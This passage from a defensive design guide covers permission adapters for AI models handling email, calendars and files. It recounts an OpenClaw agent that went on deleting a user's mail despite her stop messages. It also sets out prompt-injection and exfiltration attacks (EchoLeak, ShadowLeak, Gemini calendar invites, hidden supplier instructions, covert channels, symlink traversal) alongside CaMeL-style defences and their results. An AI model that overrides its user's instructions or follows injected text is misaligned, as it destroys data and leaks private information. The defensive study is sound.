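Her screenshots show that she sent the agent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, first asking what it was doing and finally writing "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands kept running. She could not stop them from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the processes. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that readers later told her OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, which works only if the message is the single word "stop".

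The account is Yue's own, and TechCrunch could not independently verify what happened to the inbox, according to the repost of its report in PoweredByAI's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* (2026). PC Gamer raised the possibility that the story was not real. The number of messages and the cause are also uncertain. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, gives more than 200, while the agent wrote in its apology that it had trashed or archived "hundreds", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Yue told one questioner that she had already removed the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and had not fully worked out what went wrong, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

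If her account is right, several of the defaults above would have prevented the loss, and none of them depends on the model remembering anything:

- **A read-only login.** Yue had asked only for suggestions, which require no permission to change the mailbox. With `gmail.readonly`, Google's servers would have refused every attempt to move a message to the trash.
- **Approval for the trash.** An adapter that holds each deletion until the user agrees keeps the rule in its policy. Compaction shortens the model's context and does not touch the policy.
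- **An hourly limit.** At 20 messages an hour, clearing more than 200 would have taken at least ten hours. Yue would have lost at most 20 before she reached the computer.

`gmail.modify` would not have helped, because it prevents only deletion that bypasses the trash. No mail adapter would have helped while the agent could also access her Gmail login through a shell.

Afterward, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file requiring it to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. OpenClaw's memory file survives compaction, so the model is less likely to lose this rule than an instruction in the chat. But the rule is still text that the model has to follow, and the agent admitted in the same message that it remembered her first instruction and had broken it. A stop button should also act outside the model, for example by making the adapter refuse all further calls.

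### Replying only to people in the thread

Ines may find drafts too slow for routine replies, such as confirming a delivery date. She might let the assistant send replies without asking, provided they go only to people already in the thread. Write P(T) for all the addresses that appear as senders or recipients in thread T, and R for the recipients of the new message. The adapter then sends only if

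`R ⊆ P(T)`

This rule would have stopped Monday's attack in its original form, since the outside address was not in the thread. But whoever starts a thread chooses its first participants. The attacker could copy that address on the message or ask for the contract in the reply. Either way, the attacker's address would be in P(T), and the adapter would send the contract to it.

An email can carry a "Reply-To" field, which names an address for replies that may differ from the sender's. If the adapter adds that address to the set of permitted recipients, P(T), a message that seems to come from a known supplier can redirect the reply to a different address. The adapter should ignore the field, and it should add a sender to P(T) only if the mail server has confirmed that the message came from the domain it claims.

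A stricter rule uses something that strangers cannot write. Let K be the set of addresses to which Ines has sent mail herself in the past year. The adapter sends only if

`R ⊆ P(T) ∩ K`

Messages that the assistant sent must not count towards K. Otherwise, after a single approved reply to an attacker, the assistant could send every later reply without approval.

| Case | Anyone in the thread | Only those Ines has written to herself |
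| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden text names an address outside the thread | Blocked | Blocked |
| A stranger starts a thread and asks for the contract | Sent | Blocked |
| A stranger starts a thread and copies in a second address of their own | Sent | Blocked |
| A new client asks an honest question | Sent | Held for Ines |
| An attacker has taken over a known supplier's account | Sent | Sent |
| The assistant replies to all nine people on a thread with one client's private price | Sent | Sent if Ines has written to all nine |

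The stricter rule fails in the last two cases because it checks who receives a message but not what it contains. It also delays the new client, because the adapter cannot distinguish the client's message from a stranger's attack.

For routine replies, the adapter can restrict the text as well. An operation such as `confirm_delivery(thread, date)` could insert the date into a sentence Ines wrote in advance. Even if the reply went to an attacker, it would reveal only one date. Ines should still see any free-text reply before the adapter sends it.

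### Leaks that need no sent message

An assistant that cannot send email may still be able to pass data to an outsider. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, could read an employee's email and files but could not send email on its own. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found another way to get data out through Copilot and named the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the attack from Aim's published account.

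The attacker sent the employee an email that was worded like ordinary business correspondence and got past Microsoft's classifier for prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer included a remote image whose address contained confidential details. The program displaying the answer fetched the image without the employee clicking anything.

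Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing one. The program also loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses on request. When that service requested the image from the attacker's server, it sent the stolen details in the image's address.

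Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it in June, and customers did not have to do anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the U.S. National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. With such an option, Ines could ask about a contract without the supplier's email reaching the model, but the answer might miss useful information in that email.

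The mail adapter cannot prevent this kind of leak by itself, because it does not control how the assistant displays an answer. The developer of the display has to turn off remote images or allow them only from servers that never relay requests.

ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, would have worked even with a safe display. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a demonstration in which that mode had access to both Gmail and the web. An email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. The data left through the web tool, so the remedy would have been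 to block web access in any session that reads private mail.

### Invitations as incoming text

The sender of a calendar invitation writes its title, place and description. Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from anyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. With the first setting, a stranger who knows a user's email address can put text into her calendar, and the assistant will read it when she asks what she is doing on Thursday.

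Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested how much harm hostile text could do through Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They describe 14 attack scenarios that start from invitations, emails or shared documents, and they ran their experiments on their own accounts. In a typical experiment, the user asked about upcoming events and the assistant read a hostile event title. In one case it deleted another event from the calendar. In others it opened the windows of a flat, turned on a boiler, started a video stream of the user, or sent out the contents of emails.

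Google had designed the assistant so that its calendar component could not start other components, such as the one for home appliances. The researchers got around this because the calendar component's output went back to the central model, which could start any component. Some attacks also took effect only after the user's next ordinary remark, so the harmful action did not come immediately after the assistant read the calendar.

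The researchers rated 10 of the 14 scenarios as high risk or greater. They estimated that a combination of defences would reduce every scenario to medium risk or below, but they based this on judgements about how hard an attack would become and did not test the defences. The demonstrations are better evidence than the scores because they show that the attacks could work in a commercial product, though not how often they would succeed.

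The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement that June, Google called the techniques "theoretical" and said it had deployed more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers to detect injections. The confirmations are the closest to an adapter's defaults. They would let a user stop the assistant from deleting an event or opening a window, but they don't block a hostile title that only changes what the assistant says, as in one experiment where Google Assistant read abuse aloud.

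Much of this text need not reach the model. Free/busy access shows when someone is occupied, without the details of the events. If Ines wants an hour for a dentist's appointment, the adapter can return a list of free periods, which cannot carry an instruction. Google's *CalendarScopes* describes a scope for this as viewing "your availability in your calendars". Cronofy, a company that connects calendars to other software, uses free/busy scopes for one of its services.

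Other requests need event details. To cancel lunch with Daniel, the assistant has to find out which event is the lunch. The adapter could show it the titles of events Ines created, but show invitations from outside the company only as "outside invitation" with a time until she accepts them. Acceptance is weak evidence that an invitation is safe, because Ines might accept a plausible meeting without reading a long description, so the adapter can leave out descriptions unless she asks for one.

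### Invitations as outgoing messages

An assistant that can add guests to an event can send mail, because the calendar service normally emails each guest an invitation containing the title and description. Either field can hold a paragraph from a contract. If the mail adapter blocks sending but the calendar adapter allows adding guests, a hijacked assistant can still write to anyone. Turning off the notification email does not fully solve this, because the event may still appear in the guest's calendar.

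Changes and cancellations also produce messages, as Tuesday's mistake did. Ines's calendar adapter could use these defaults:

| Operation | Default | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See free and busy times | Free | The result contains no text from strangers |
| Read event details | Free for Ines's own events; limited for invitations | Outsiders write the invitations |
| Create an event without guests | Free, up to 10 an hour | Ines can delete it, and nobody else hears of it |
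| Invite, move or cancel guests | On approval, with the names shown | Each guest may receive a message |
| Delete an event without guests | Free, after the adapter saves a copy | Ines can restore it from the copy |
| Create or change a repeating event | On approval, with an end date | One call can affect years of events |
| Change who can see the calendar | Absent | One call can expose everything in it |
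| Delete a whole calendar | Absent | Ines almost never needs it |

Repeating events weaken a limit on the number of tool calls. If the contract review took place every week for a year, deleting the series would remove 52 meetings with one call. Each occurrence therefore needs its own identifier, and the ordinary delete operation should accept only identifiers for single occurrences. An approval prompt for deleting the series should give the number of meetings and the last date, because the title "Contract review" would look the same for one meeting as for the whole series.

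Sharing a calendar is more dangerous than sending any single invitation. Google lets a calendar's owner grant access to a person, a group, a whole domain or the public, and anyone with the reader role can see the calendar's events. If the assistant made Ines's calendar public, everyone could see her meetings, including any she added later, without the assistant having to send a message.

Google's permissions can enforce part of this. Google's *Class CalendarService.Scope* shows that the full calendar scope includes sharing and permanently deleting calendars, so the adapter should not request it. Narrower scopes give access to events without allowing calendar sharing. But none of them allows creating events without also allowing invitations, so the adapter itself has to leave guests off the events it creates. Gmail's scopes similarly don't allow drafting without also allowing sending.

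Google describes the `calendar.app.created` scope as permission to create secondary calendars and manage the events on them. Combined with free/busy access, it would let the assistant avoid clashes and add appointments to its own calendar without being able to change Ines's main one. A developer should test this combination first, because a user in the Google forum thread *Scope issue Calendar API* reported an insufficient permission error after trying these two scopes with a third for listing calendars.

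### An operation that creates an event without guests

Suppose Ines asks the assistant to reserve an hour for the dentist. The adapter offers this operation:

```json
{
  "name": "create_private_event",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "title":   { "type": "string",
                   "pattern": "^[A-Za-z0-9 ,'-]{1,60}$" },
      "date":    { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
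      "start":   { "type": "string",
                   "pattern": "^([01][0-9]|2[0-3]):(00|15|30|45)$" },
      "minutes": { "type": "integer",
                   "enum": [15, 30, 45, 60, 90, 120] }
    },
    "required": ["title", "date", "start", "minutes"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema has no field for guests, and it rejects any field that it does not list. The adapter's code fills in everything else that the calendar service needs:

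```text
require today <= args.date <= today + 180 days
require events_reserved(session.user, last_hour) < 10
require is_shared(session.assistant_calendar) == false

start = local_time(session.user, args.date, args.start)

event = {
    calendar:    session.assistant_calendar,
    title:       args.title,
    start:       start,
    end:         start + args.minutes,
    guests:      [],
    repeats:     never,
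    description: "",
    location:    "",
    video_link:  none,
    visibility:  private
}
```

The code then reserves the action, carries it out and logs it in the same way as `move_message`. It returns only a status and the new event's ID.

The model can choose among 181 dates, 96 starting times and 6 durations, which gives 104,256 combinations, or about 17 bits. The title can carry about 363 bits, so it accounts for nearly all of what the model can vary. The title's pattern excludes full stops, slashes and the @ sign so that calendar programs don't turn part of a title into a link or an address. It also excludes accented letters, which a developer would have to add for many users.

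If Ines later shared the assistant's calendar with a client, the client could read the title of each new event, even though the event had no guests. The adapter therefore checks for sharing and refuses to create events there until she stops sharing the calendar or chooses another one.

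## Data passing from one permitted tool to another

On Friday Ines asks her assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss", John Doe. The assistant needs one call to read the calendar and another to send the message. For this task Ines has let it send mail without asking, provided she has written to the recipient herself in the past year. Her calendar holds three events:

| Time | Event | Written by | Invited |
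| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:30 | Project stand-up | Ines | Ines, John, Daniel |
| 11:00 | Hospital appointment | Ines | Ines |
| 15:00 | Delivery review | A supplier | Ines, the supplier |

The supplier's invitation contains a hidden instruction to send the day's schedule to the supplier. The model follows it and calls the mail adapter with the supplier's address and the text of all three events. The call is well formed, and the recipient rule allows the address because Ines writes to the supplier every month. Both adapters have worked correctly, but the supplier now knows that Ines is going to hospital.

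Each adapter decides about one call at a time, but the harm here comes from the connection between two calls. Write Readers(v) for the people allowed to read a value v, and R for the recipients of a message. A safe sequence of calls has to satisfy

`R ⊆ Readers(v) for every value v that affected the message`

The mail adapter cannot check this condition because it receives the body as plain text, with no record of where the text came from. Searching the body for phrases from the calendar would miss a paraphrase. The model has read all three events, so anything it writes afterwards may depend on any of them. Avoiding the lethal trifecta would prevent the theft by removing one of the assistant's abilities, whereas this condition would only stop particular values from reaching particular people.

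Text can also do harm by travelling the other way. If the supplier's invitation makes the assistant add "please approve the supplier's invoice today" to the schedule, John receives a false request in a message from Ines. The message leaks no private data, but it may lead John to pay the invoice.

### Six ways to separate reading from acting

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They offer six design patterns that restrict what an assistant can do in exchange for stronger protection, though hostile text can still have some influence under each one.

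In the action-selector pattern, the model chooses from a list of ready-made actions and never sees their results. Ines's developer would write an action called `email_schedule_to_boss`, whose code reads the calendar, formats the events and sends them to John. The model never reads the supplier's text, so the text cannot influence it, but the code may still copy a misleading event title into John's email. The developer also has to anticipate every request.

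The plan-then-execute pattern lets the model choose its own calls, but it must choose them before it reads any data. Its plan for the schedule is:

```text
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The model fills in the blank after it has read the calendar, so the supplier's text can control the body of the message but nothing else in the plan.

Map-reduce gives each piece of untrusted data to a separate model call that has no tools. Ordinary code, or a model that receives only restricted answers such as numbers, then combines the results. For the schedule, a separate call could label each event "work" or "private", and code would list the work events. The supplier's invitation could change the label for its own event but not for the hospital appointment, which a different call handles.

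The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a privileged model that can call tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model would write the schedule, and ordinary software would store it in a variable such as `$SCHEDULE`. The privileged model can call a tool to send `$SCHEDULE` to John without reading its contents, but the supplier's text can still control those contents.

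In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a whole program, which can include loops and conditions as well as tool calls. The supplier's text can still control the message body and can also affect any condition the program tests. If the program copies Daniel in whenever Ines has more than five meetings, a supplier could trigger the copy by sending extra invitations.

Context minimisation limits the effect of hostile text in the user's message. Suppose Ines pastes a website paragraph containing a hidden instruction into her request. The system turns her request into a calendar query and removes the request from the context before the model writes anything else. The pasted paragraph can affect the query but not the wording of the email. This does not protect against the supplier's invitation, which arrives later with the query's results.

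### What a fixed plan leaves open

In their case study of an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider user confirmation, a fixed plan or program, and the dual-model pattern. They expect a fixed plan to reduce the assistant's usefulness only slightly, since untrusted data should rarely determine which actions it takes or in what order. But the plan has to be flexible enough for a request such as "notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week", where the number of messages and the recipients aren't known in advance. If the assistant finds those recipients in untrusted data, the fixed plan no longer protects the choice of recipients.

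For the schedule, the recipient is fixed and an attacker can change only the body. Who could benefit from that change depends on who receives the message. John already works with Ines, so the main risk is that the message deceives him. If the supplier had asked when Ines was free, and she had told the assistant to reply, the attacker would receive the reply. A hidden instruction could then make the assistant gather extra information and hide it in the reply as non-printing characters.

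Ines might approve such a reply even after reading it carefully, because she cannot see those characters. The adapter can remove them with ordinary code, but the model could instead hide information in its word choice or the order of a list. Restricting recipients to colleagues would prevent most theft, but it would not stop a message that asks a colleague to ignore a security alert. The dual-model pattern has the same weakness, because the privileged model passes on a draft it cannot inspect.

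### CaMeL's labels and checks

Google DeepMind's CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the code-then-execute pattern with information-flow control, a set of methods for tracking data through a program and restricting where it can go. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle the schedule as follows:

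1. The planning model reads Ines's request and the tool descriptions and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It has not seen the calendar.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches provenance labels to each value, with *Sources* recording where the value came from and *Readers* recording who may read it.
3. When the program needs to process untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which has no tools. It stores the model's answer as a labelled value.
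4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function that examines the arguments and their labels and either allows or denies the call.

The program for the schedule could be:

```python
events = calendar.read(today)
body = quarantined_model("List these events by time", events)
email.send(to="john.doe@company.com", body=body)
```

Ines gave the assistant John's address when she set it up, so the address counts as hers. A value computed from several others inherits all their sources and keeps only the readers they have in common. The labels are therefore:

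| Value | Sources | Readers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John's address | Ines | Anyone |
| Project stand-up | Ines | Ines, John, Daniel |
| Hospital appointment | Ines | Ines |
| Delivery review | Supplier | Ines, supplier |
| `body` | Ines, supplier | Ines |

Ines is the only person allowed to read all three events, so she is the only reader of `body`. A strict policy that required `recipient ∈ Readers(body)` would stop the message to the supplier. It would also stop the message to John, which is what Ines asked for. A more practical policy treats her choice of recipient as consent:

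```python
def check_send(to, body):
    if to.sources <= {"Ines"}:
        return Allowed()
    if to.value in body.readers:
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("The recipient may not read this message.")
```

This version lets the schedule go to John. If the program instead took the recipient's address from the supplier's invitation, the policy would deny the call, because the address's source would be the supplier, who is not a reader of `body`.

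The practical policy has two gaps. John learns about the hospital appointment, which Ines may have forgotten was in her calendar, and the body can still contain a false request from the supplier's text. A rule against untrusted text in the body would prevent the false request, but Ines could then never send a schedule that included the wording of an outside invitation. With the labels, the assistant can instead ask Ines about the hospital appointment and replace the supplier's title with "outside invitation".

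### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes an early finding that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, but gives no matching figure for an undefended agent.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With policy checks off, it completed 32 of the 48 runs using GPT-5.2 and 34 using MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise rates, but the drop suggests that the policies account for much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness.

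Garby and colleagues also separated the attacks that a fixed program should defeat from those that need a policy. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack required a tool call that a program for the user's task would not normally contain. The labels and policies matter mainly for the other 47. With checks off, attacks in those 47 combinations succeeded in three of 141 runs with MiMo-v2.5 and in none with GPT-5.2. With checks on, CaMeL resisted every attack in the runs that finished, but many runs under attack did not finish.

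In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with undefended agents and with their own system on three recent models. The attack figures below are for the most successful group of attacks on each model.

| Model | Measure | Undefended | CaMeL | PACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Attack success | 48.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | Utility score | 62.6% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
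| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Attack success | 99.8% | 28.1% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Utility score | 75.7% | 60.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Attack success | 100.0% | 36.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Utility score | 73.8% | 57.0% | 72.1% |

The rates of 28% and 36% for CaMeL are far higher than those Garby and colleagues reported. Reporting only the worst group of attacks may explain some of the difference, and the two teams used different models and tasks. The PACE team also had a rival system to promote. A gap this large suggests that CaMeL's results depend heavily on who writes its policies and runs the test.

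*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also reports a large loss of utility with CaMeL in tests with newly generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.5% against CaMeL, whose utility was 27.5%. PromptArmor, another defence tested, let through 7.5% of attacks but kept a utility of 90%. Some users of a calendar assistant might reasonably prefer PromptArmor's balance of security and utility, but a bank might not.

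### Checking each call without a fixed plan

PACE lets the model read data and choose its next step as an ordinary agent does, and puts its checks immediately before each tool call. For the schedule, it would work like this:

1. Code turns Ines's request into capabilities that limit the purpose, data, arguments, number of uses and expiry time. Here they allow reading today's events and sending one message to John. Text that the model writes cannot create or widen them.
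2. When the model proposes a message, PACE freezes the arguments so that they cannot change during the check.
3. PACE compares the arguments with values that earlier calls returned. A match connects the message to the calendar event that supplied the text.
4. A path check looks for any route from untrusted or protected data to a harmful action and finds the cheapest way to cut it. This usually means blocking the call.
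5. An effect check compares what the call would do with the capabilities. It covers nine requirements, including confidentiality, budget and expiry.

John's message contains the supplier's text, so the path check would propose blocking it. The effect check would find that Ines authorised the message, and PACE would restore it. PACE would refuse a message to the supplier because no capability covers it.

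Restoring calls keeps PACE usable but weakens its formal guarantee. The proof that PACE cuts every recorded path applies only if the final action preserves the cut, and a restored call does not. Li and colleagues tested the version that can restore calls. PACE also cannot recognise private text that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into fragments. If the model changed "hospital appointment" to "medical visit", the comparison in step 3 would find no match.

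The researchers also tested the parts separately on a subset of AgentDojo. The path check alone reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero but cut utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack and kept utility at 64.6%, compared with 67.2% for the complete system. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing each action with the user's request, much as a temporary grant does. Tracking the data added no measurable security on this subset.

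An automated attacker that adapted to PACE's responses failed on all 30 of its targets, although it succeeded on 21 against an undefended agent. With only 30 cases, its true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4%. On a subset of another benchmark, AgentDyn, PACE reduced utility from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### Checking the program before it runs

CaMeL checks a tool call against its policies only when the program reaches that call. If a long program fails at its last step, it has already made every earlier call. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with CaMeLoT, which checks the whole program before it runs.

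CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite-state machine, a diagram of the steps it can reach and the possible moves between them. It marks values from outside tools or the quarantined model as tainted. A model checker, which is a program that searches every path through such a diagram, then tests rules such as

`AG(call_send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted)`

AG means that the rule must hold at every point on every path. If a program for the schedule took the recipient's address from a calendar event, CaMeLoT would reject the program before reading the calendar. It would then send the planning model the path that broke the rule, so that the model could write a better program.

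Rules can also cover the order of events. `A[¬call_send_email U confirmed]` forbids sending until Ines has confirmed, and `AF(call_send_email)` requires that the schedule is eventually sent on every path. CaMeL's own policies each check a single call, so they cannot easily express either rule.

On AgentDojo, CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies on where a value came from. The two systems agreed on 59 of 75 programs, and most disagreements arose because CaMeL used information available only during the run. The schedule has this problem, since CaMeLoT cannot determine who may read today's events until the assistant has fetched the guest lists. CaMeLoT therefore leaves confidentiality to CaMeL. It also ignores the exact conditions in loops and branches, so it may reject a safe program.

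In a security-monitoring scenario, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that its designers had written, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The designers chose rules that CaMeL cannot express, so the result shows how the systems differ but does not measure how often the difference would matter.

### Leaks through the choice of action

An assistant can reveal private data by whether it acts, even if the message itself contains nothing private. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can miss such a leak. A version of their example for the schedule is:

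```python
a = True
b = True
if "hospital" in schedule:
    a = False
if a:
    b = False
if b:
    email.send(to=supplier, body="Confirmed")
```

If Ines has a hospital appointment, the program sets `a` to false and CaMeL labels `a` private. The program then skips the line that would change `b`, so `b` keeps its original value and public label, and the supplier receives "Confirmed". If she has no appointment, `b` becomes false and the supplier receives nothing. The supplier can therefore work out whether she is going to hospital, even though every label CaMeL checks permits the message.

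A planning model is unlikely to write this program by accident, and it writes the program before reading the supplier's text, so that text cannot influence what it writes. But hostile text that Ines pasted into her request might lead the model to write it. CaMeL would block the simpler program that tests the schedule directly before sending, because CaMeL does track conditions on the branch a program takes.

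CaMeL runs its interpreter in a loop that retries after a failure, and its labels do not cover this loop. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of private data, so 20 attempts could distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possibilities.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close these gaps. It keeps labels on the conversation with the model as well as on ordinary values, and the retry loop runs inside the language. It stops a program that would let a private condition change a public record. They gave a machine-checked proof that private inputs can affect public results only by affecting whether the program finishes. Suppose the program fails to finish with probability p under one possible schedule and q under another. The probability of each public outcome may then differ between the two schedules, but across all outcomes these differences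 add up to at most p + q. If p is 2% and q is 4%, for example, the total is at most six percentage points.

For tasks that need an exception to the rules, LLMbda has an `endorse` operation that marks untrusted data as trusted. If the quarantined model may describe Ines's day only as "free", "light" or "busy", hostile text can influence the answer by at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Endorsing a whole email body would give the attacker much more influence. The proof still guarantees that private data is protected after an endorsement, but the endorsed text can now influence trusted actions.

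Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, tries its program on simulated tools before running it on the real ones. On the banking tasks it completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, about as many as CaMeL without policies. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs across three models. In both cases, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced those instructions. Labels could prevent this only by blocking any use of the file, which would also prevent the legitimate payment.

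Tallam and Miller point out that actions can also reveal data through their number, timing or errors. If the assistant requests a map for each of Ines's meetings, the map service's operator can tell how many she has. They suggest combining or limiting repeated requests but do not test either measure.

### Text that passes between agents

Labels protect data only while software keeps them attached. Suppose one agent reads Ines's calendar, another sends her mail, and a third coordinates them, each using CaMeL separately. The coordinator writes "Send this schedule to John" followed by the text of the events, which includes text written by a supplier. The mail agent treats the whole message as its user's instruction, so its planning model processes the supplier's text as if Ines had written it.

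*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this failure with a request to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. Hidden text in the database contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The database agent's and coordinator's programs stayed the same, but the notification agent added an email to that address.

To protect data passing between agents, multi-CaMeL sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that most attacks in the benchmark did not exploit the gap between separate CaMeLs, although a determined attacker could.

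### Tasks that depend on what the assistant reads

Ines might say, "Do whatever John asks in his last email, then send him my schedule." As with the email from Alice in Progent's example, the assistant cannot plan the whole task until it reads John's email, and hostile text in that email could then influence the plan.

The planning model can get round this by writing a general program that carries out any instruction it finds. It did so in the reruns by Garby and colleagues when a task told it to follow the instructions in a file. With policy checks off, an attacker who controlled the file could then choose the tool calls, despite the separation between planning and reading. A safer option is for the assistant to stop after reading the email and ask Ines to approve the new steps, as Progent does when a task needs wider permissions.

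Programs can handle some uncertainty by including a branch for each foreseeable situation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to agents that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard. Their programs needed about 40 branches on average, compared with fewer than four for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models running without the restriction.

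An attacker can still influence which branch the program follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice could lead the agent to click on it and visit the attacker's website. The attacker does not have to add an action, because the program already contains an instruction to close cookie notices. Labels help little here because a click at a given position could do anything. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model, but they expect any such defence to remain probabilistic.

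### Who writes the policies

Each new tool needs a rule for labelling its results and, if it can change anything, a policy for its calls. Nikolaou and colleagues count 46 labelling rules and 28 policies for the four sets of tools in AgentDojo. A large organisation may have hundreds of tools, and Tallam and Miller warn that its policies could become duplicated and inconsistent. They recommend writing common rules once and reusing them.

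A policy also has to express what people would want, which is harder than listing the tools. The policy should allow the message to John only if Ines's request counts as permission to tell him about the hospital. Her developer could decide this once for everyone, but another employee might want the opposite. Sorting actions by risk, as Tallam and Miller suggest, would reduce prompts, but Ines would still have to decide whether John should see the appointment.

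## File system adapters

Labels stay attached to a value after a tool returns it. A file system adapter controls which files the assistant can read in the first place, and which ones it can change. Files need more care than messages or events in one respect, because other programs on the same computer read them and some run what they read.

### Why checking the path is not enough

The workspace is the directory tree in which an agent may work. Suppose Ines asks for the minutes of a meeting, and the adapter sets the workspace to `/home/ines/project/notes`. A simple check would accept any path that begins with those characters, including all four paths below.

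| Path in the tool call | What opens |
| --- | --- |
| `/home/ines/project/notes/plan.md` | The plan, as intended |
| `/home/ines/project/notes-old/plan.md` | A file in a different folder |
| `/home/ines/project/notes/../contracts/draft.txt` | A contract |
| `/home/ines/project/notes/latest/id_ed25519` | Ines's private login key, if `latest` is a link to the folder that holds it |

A better text check handles the second and third paths by requiring a slash after `notes` and working out where each `..` leads. Even this is easy to get wrong. For example, Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, an article for Go programmers, points out that on Windows the name `CONOUT$` refers to the console, not a file.

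Processing the text will not catch the last path, because `latest` is a symbolic link, a directory entry that stores another path. When a program opens the link, the operating system goes to the stored path. Links can arrive from outside. Neil describes a program that unpacks an archive, creates a link the archive contains, and then writes the next file through that link.

Resolving all links before checking the path leaves another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The adapter may see that `latest` is an ordinary folder and approve the path, but another process can replace the folder with a link before the adapter opens the file. A process can also move a directory while the system is following a path through it, so that `..` leads somewhere the adapter did not check. These attacks require a process on the computer that changes files at the right moment, and an agent with a shell can start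 one itself.

### Opening files beneath a directory

The remedy is to let the operating system do the check while it opens the file. On Linux, the adapter opens the workspace directory once, when it starts, and keeps the descriptor, a number that identifies the open directory to the kernel. For each request, it passes that descriptor and a relative path to the `openat2` system call. According to the Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, the `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag makes the call fail if any step in following the path leaves the directory. With this flag, the kernel also rejects absolute paths and links that contain them. If a `..` might have led outside the directory because something moved during the call, the kernel returns an error and the adapter can try again.

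The older call `openat` also takes a directory descriptor, but it does not confine access to that directory. It accepts absolute paths and follows links out of the directory, according to a proposal by a Go developer. Go has offered a safe equivalent, `os.Root`, since version 1.24, which works on Windows and macOS as well as Linux.

After opening a file, the adapter should use the file descriptor for all later operations on that file. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* explains that a descriptor keeps referring to the same file whatever happens to the path.

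`RESOLVE_BENEATH` does not stop a path from crossing into another disk or folder that an administrator has mounted inside the workspace. Blocking that requires the additional flag `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`. Neither flag detects a hard link, a second name for the same file, so a file in the workspace that also has a name outside it opens normally. The adapter can refuse files that have more than one name, but some package managers create many of these. Node.js, which usually runs adapters written in JavaScript, has no file functions like `openat`, as Neil notes. Developers of these adapters therefore need an operating-system sandbox around the adapter to enforce the boundary.

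### One safe write

Ines asks the assistant to correct the plan. The model supplies the identifier of an existing file and the new text, and the adapter carries out the change as follows:

```text
# Once, when the adapter starts
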